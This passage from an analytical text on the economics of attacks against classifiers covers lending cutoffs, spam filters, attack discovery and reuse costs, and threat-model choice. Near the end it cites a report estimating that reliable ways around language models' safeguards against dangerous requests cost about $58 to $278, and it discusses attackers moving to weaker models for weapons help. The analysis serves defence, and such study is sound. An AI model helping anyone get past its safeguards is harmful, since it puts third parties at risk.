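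Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build a richer model from prospect theory, which describes how people make decisions under risk. In their model, people give losses more weight than equal gains, judge their prospects against a rough personal reference point, and overestimate small chances of success. A classifier designed for rational agents can then reject qualified people who changed nothing, because it guards against changes that people never make, or accept unqualified people who change more than a rational agent would.

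Loss aversion alone can cause a large error. The simulations usually assume that a cost feels 2.25 times as large as a gain of the same size. If the lender's applicants felt that way about the price of points, their reach would fall from 2 points to about 0.9, and a cutoff of 8 would wrongly reject about 11% of all applicants.

Across six datasets, the accuracy of classifiers designed for rational agents fell by 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points when the simulated agents responded less rationally. Classifiers trained on the behavioural model were 9 to 13 points more accurate against these agents. But the agents' behaviour was based on the same kind of psychological theory as the training, so the comparison favours the behavioural classifiers. To fit the model to real people, a defender would need to see their features before and after they changed them, which a lender rarely does.

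The little evidence available suggests that professional attackers don't attack in the way researchers usually simulate. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared research on attacks with practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who used gradients, the calculations behind methods such as projected gradient descent, to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same finding in discussing systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. It describes simple changes made blindly as the most practical attacks, because outsiders can't see inside these systems or easily test inputs on them.

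This is evidence that real people don't behave like the worst-case attacker, or like the strategic agent, who knows the classifier and responds to it perfectly. It is only weak evidence that classifiers are safe, because defenders may never notice the attacks that worked best, and an attacker who can't compute gradients may still succeed by trial and error.

How much the assumption of a perfect response matters depends on who is responding. If every successful change harms the defender, as with spam, the assumption is cautious, because a spammer who responds imperfectly gets through less often unless he is willing to spend more than he earns. If honest people also have to respond, as in lending, the assumption isn't cautious, because the lender relies on qualified applicants to work out how to reach the cutoff.

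### Who pays for an attack

A cost function c(x, x') assigns each person the full cost of their own change, but many attacks are expensive to discover and cheap to repeat. Suppose a trick for getting past a filter costs 1,000 to find and 0.10 to use, and each use earns 2. If the 1,000 is set against the gain from one use, the model predicts that nobody will look for the trick. But each use earns 1.90 after its own cost, so an attacker recovers the 1,000 after 527 uses.

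In general, if F is the cost of discovery, m the cost of each use and v the average gain per use, an attack that the attacker can use n times is worthwhile when

v > F/n + m.

People other than the one who finds the trick can also benefit from it. A seller who charges 1 recovers his 1,000 after 1,112 sales, and every buyer still makes a profit of 0.90 after paying the 0.10 to use the trick.

This count assumes the seller also spends 0.10 on delivering each copy. The darknet price lists that Kireev and colleagues used for their cost estimates suggest that many attackers buy what they need. A defence that sets a separate budget for each case, as theirs does, can underestimate an attacker who reuses one discovery across thousands of cases.

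Scale can also work against attackers, as Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They ask why most Internet users come to no apparent harm each year, even though most neglect basic precautions. In their account, someone who attacks users en masse has to make a profit on average, across all the people he tries. Security advice often assumes instead that a user is only as safe as the weakest link, so a single flaw is enough for an attacker.

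Their example is a thief who knows that some people use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose it costs $1 to find out the name of a user's dog, the name opens one account in 10,000, and each of those accounts yields $1,000. A thief who tries a million users spends $1 million and earns $100,000. A hundred of those users were profitable targets, but he couldn't tell in advance which ones.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that take effort for each one. An attacker who has to work on each victim needs victims worth far more than average and a way to identify them. For the first kind of attack, Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reports Herley's explanation that rewards grow in proportion to the number of victims while costs grow more slowly, so it pays to attack everyone.

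The formula accounts for both effects. If each use of an attack earns more than it costs on average, enough repetition will recover any discovery cost. Otherwise, as with the dog's name, no amount of repetition will make the attack profitable. A defender should therefore estimate the cost of repeating an attack separately from the cost of finding it.

Defenders can also limit the number of uses. A filter that blocks the trick after 500 uses leaves its discoverer with a loss of 50. Independent attackers also reduce each other's returns by competing for the same victims, according to an abstract of a talk by Herley, published by TV Worldwide. If rivals cut the gain per use from 2 to 0.50, the trick takes 2,500 uses to recover its cost. But blocking tricks quickly conflicts with delaying updates to keep patient opponents from steering the model, so an email provider may have to decide which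 problem is worse.

### Attackers who want more than money

The economic argument is strongest for for-profit crime. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) describes attackers who prey on ordinary Internet users as tightly constrained, because their gains are finite, their costs are not zero and they must expect to make a profit. He considers the traditional approach of protecting against every attack suitable for systems that need high assurance, but entirely inappropriate for this kind of crime.

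A political extremist or an intelligence service may not need to make a profit. The model of Ebrahimi and colleagues helps show why this matters, because each agent in it has both a reward for success and a separate budget. A borrower stops spending when the cost reaches the value of the loan, but an ideological attacker may value success so highly that only his budget stops him. Making attacks more expensive still helps the defender if the budget is small, but reducing the reward may not.

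A state's budget can be large enough to make the cost limit irrelevant. In the lending example, an opponent who will spend 10 can reach the top of the scale from any starting score, so no cutoff keeps him out. He also doesn't have to attack thousands of people to cover his costs. If he wants one particular bank account, he can try the dog's name, then the street where the owner grew up, and keep guessing until something works, so Florêncio and Herley's argument about averages doesn't mean that account is safe.

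Even these attackers have other ways to reach their goals, which limits what they will spend on fooling a classifier. An intelligence service that could bribe an employee for $10,000 has no reason to spend $1 million on fooling the classifier instead. Raising the cost of fooling it far above $10,000 therefore gains the defender little, unless bribery also becomes harder. The defender can use this to bound what an attacker would spend on the classifier without estimating how much the attacker values success, but must know what the other routes are and what they cost.

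Attackers of this kind are rare, but they can still account for most of the expected harm. Suppose one user in 100 is a fraudster who causes a loss of 100, and one in a million is a saboteur who causes a loss of 10 million. The expected loss per user is 1 from fraudsters and 10 from saboteurs, so a defence that stops every fraudster but no saboteur would remove only about a tenth of the total. The attacker's gain helps predict how hard he will try, but the defender's loss determines how much is worth spending to stop him, and the two can be very different.

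### When attacks become cheaper

An accurate estimate of attackers' costs can be wrong a year later. The guarantee of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld still holds if costs change but stay within the set the defender planned for. Automation can push costs outside that set by doing work that attackers used to do by hand.

The table shows what happens to the lender as the price of a point falls.

| Price of a point | Reach | Error if the cutoff stays at 8 | Lowest possible error |
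|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 20% | 0%, with a cutoff of 10 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 30% | 10%, with a cutoff of 10 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 60% | 40%, the same as rejecting everyone |

Down to a price of 0.5 per point, the lender can cancel the effect by raising its cutoff, although qualified applicants then spend an average of 1 each, half the value of the loan. Below that price, the scale ends before the cutoff can go high enough, and the score soon becomes useless. The change from harmless to ruinous price falls is fairly sudden, so a lender that has coped so far has little reason to assume that it will cope with the next fall.

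Automation also makes it cheaper to find new tricks. If the trick in the earlier example cost 100 to find instead of 1,000, the attacker would recover that cost after 53 uses, and a filter that blocked it after 500 would act far too late to prevent a profit. Defenders can also use automation to block tricks sooner or check more claims. Audits with penalties, as in the model of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, can keep faking expensive even when the fake costs almost nothing to produce.

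Attackers can also move to a provider with weaker defences. This often benefits a lender, because it avoids the losses from applicants who game another lender's rule instead. It is a problem when the harm falls on third parties. If someone wants a language model's help with a weapon, one company's refusal does not make the victims safer when another company's model complies. The relevant cost is then the attacker's lowest cost among all the providers whose models are good enough for the purpose.

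Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 report by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that finding a reliable way around the safeguards against dangerous requests cost about $58 for one leading language model and $278 for another. They found no reliable way around the safeguards of two others, but warn that malicious users whom one model refuses could try another. The estimates cover only the testers' own costs with their own tools, not the risk of a banned account or a criminal charge. They still suggest that a company that measures only its own safeguards could greatly overestimate what an attacker has to pay.

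Strong safeguards on one model remain useful if the alternatives are less capable. An attacker weighs the value of each model's help against the effort and expense of getting it, and may gain little from a model that is easy to misuse but gives poor advice. The benefit lasts only until a model with weaker safeguards becomes as capable.

### Choosing a threat model

A cost-bounded model suits a defender who faces many financially motivated opponents and whose rule also applies to honest people. Lending, spam filtering and online marketplaces mostly fit this description. The defender should have at least a plausible range for costs and gains, and be able to notice when the estimates are wrong and withstand the mistakes made before then. If qualified people must respond to the rule too, the defender also needs evidence about how they behave.

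A worst-case model is better when a single successful attack would be disastrous, when the attacker can choose the target, or when nobody can estimate what an attack would cost. The model still needs a limit on the changes an attacker can make. That limit should reflect what is physically or technically possible, because a limit based on current prices would again rely on an assumption about the attacker's costs.

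A defender can sometimes use both models without a trade-off. The lender does equally badly against a worst-case attacker at every cutoff from 4 to 8, so it may as well choose 8, which is perfect against strategic applicants. In the image experiments of Ehrenberg and colleagues, however, training for the wrong goal made the defender do worse, so it had to weigh how likely each kind of attacker was.

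When the two models recommend different rules, a defender can often use each rule for different decisions. A bank could use a cost-bounded rule for ordinary loans and check documents for every loan above a certain size, whatever the applicant's score. A company that runs a language model could rely on prices and account bans to discourage spam, but test its safeguards against weapons requests assuming that someone will spend as much money and effort as it takes.

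A simple way to test how much a mistake about costs matters is to repeat the cost-bounded analysis with much lower prices. If the best available rule still performs well, a moderate mistake will do limited harm as long as the defender adjusts in time. When points sell for a quarter of their original price, the lender's lowest possible error is 40%, no better than against the worst-case attacker. If the lender expects prices to fall that far, it should start verifying applicants' incomes directly before the score stops working.
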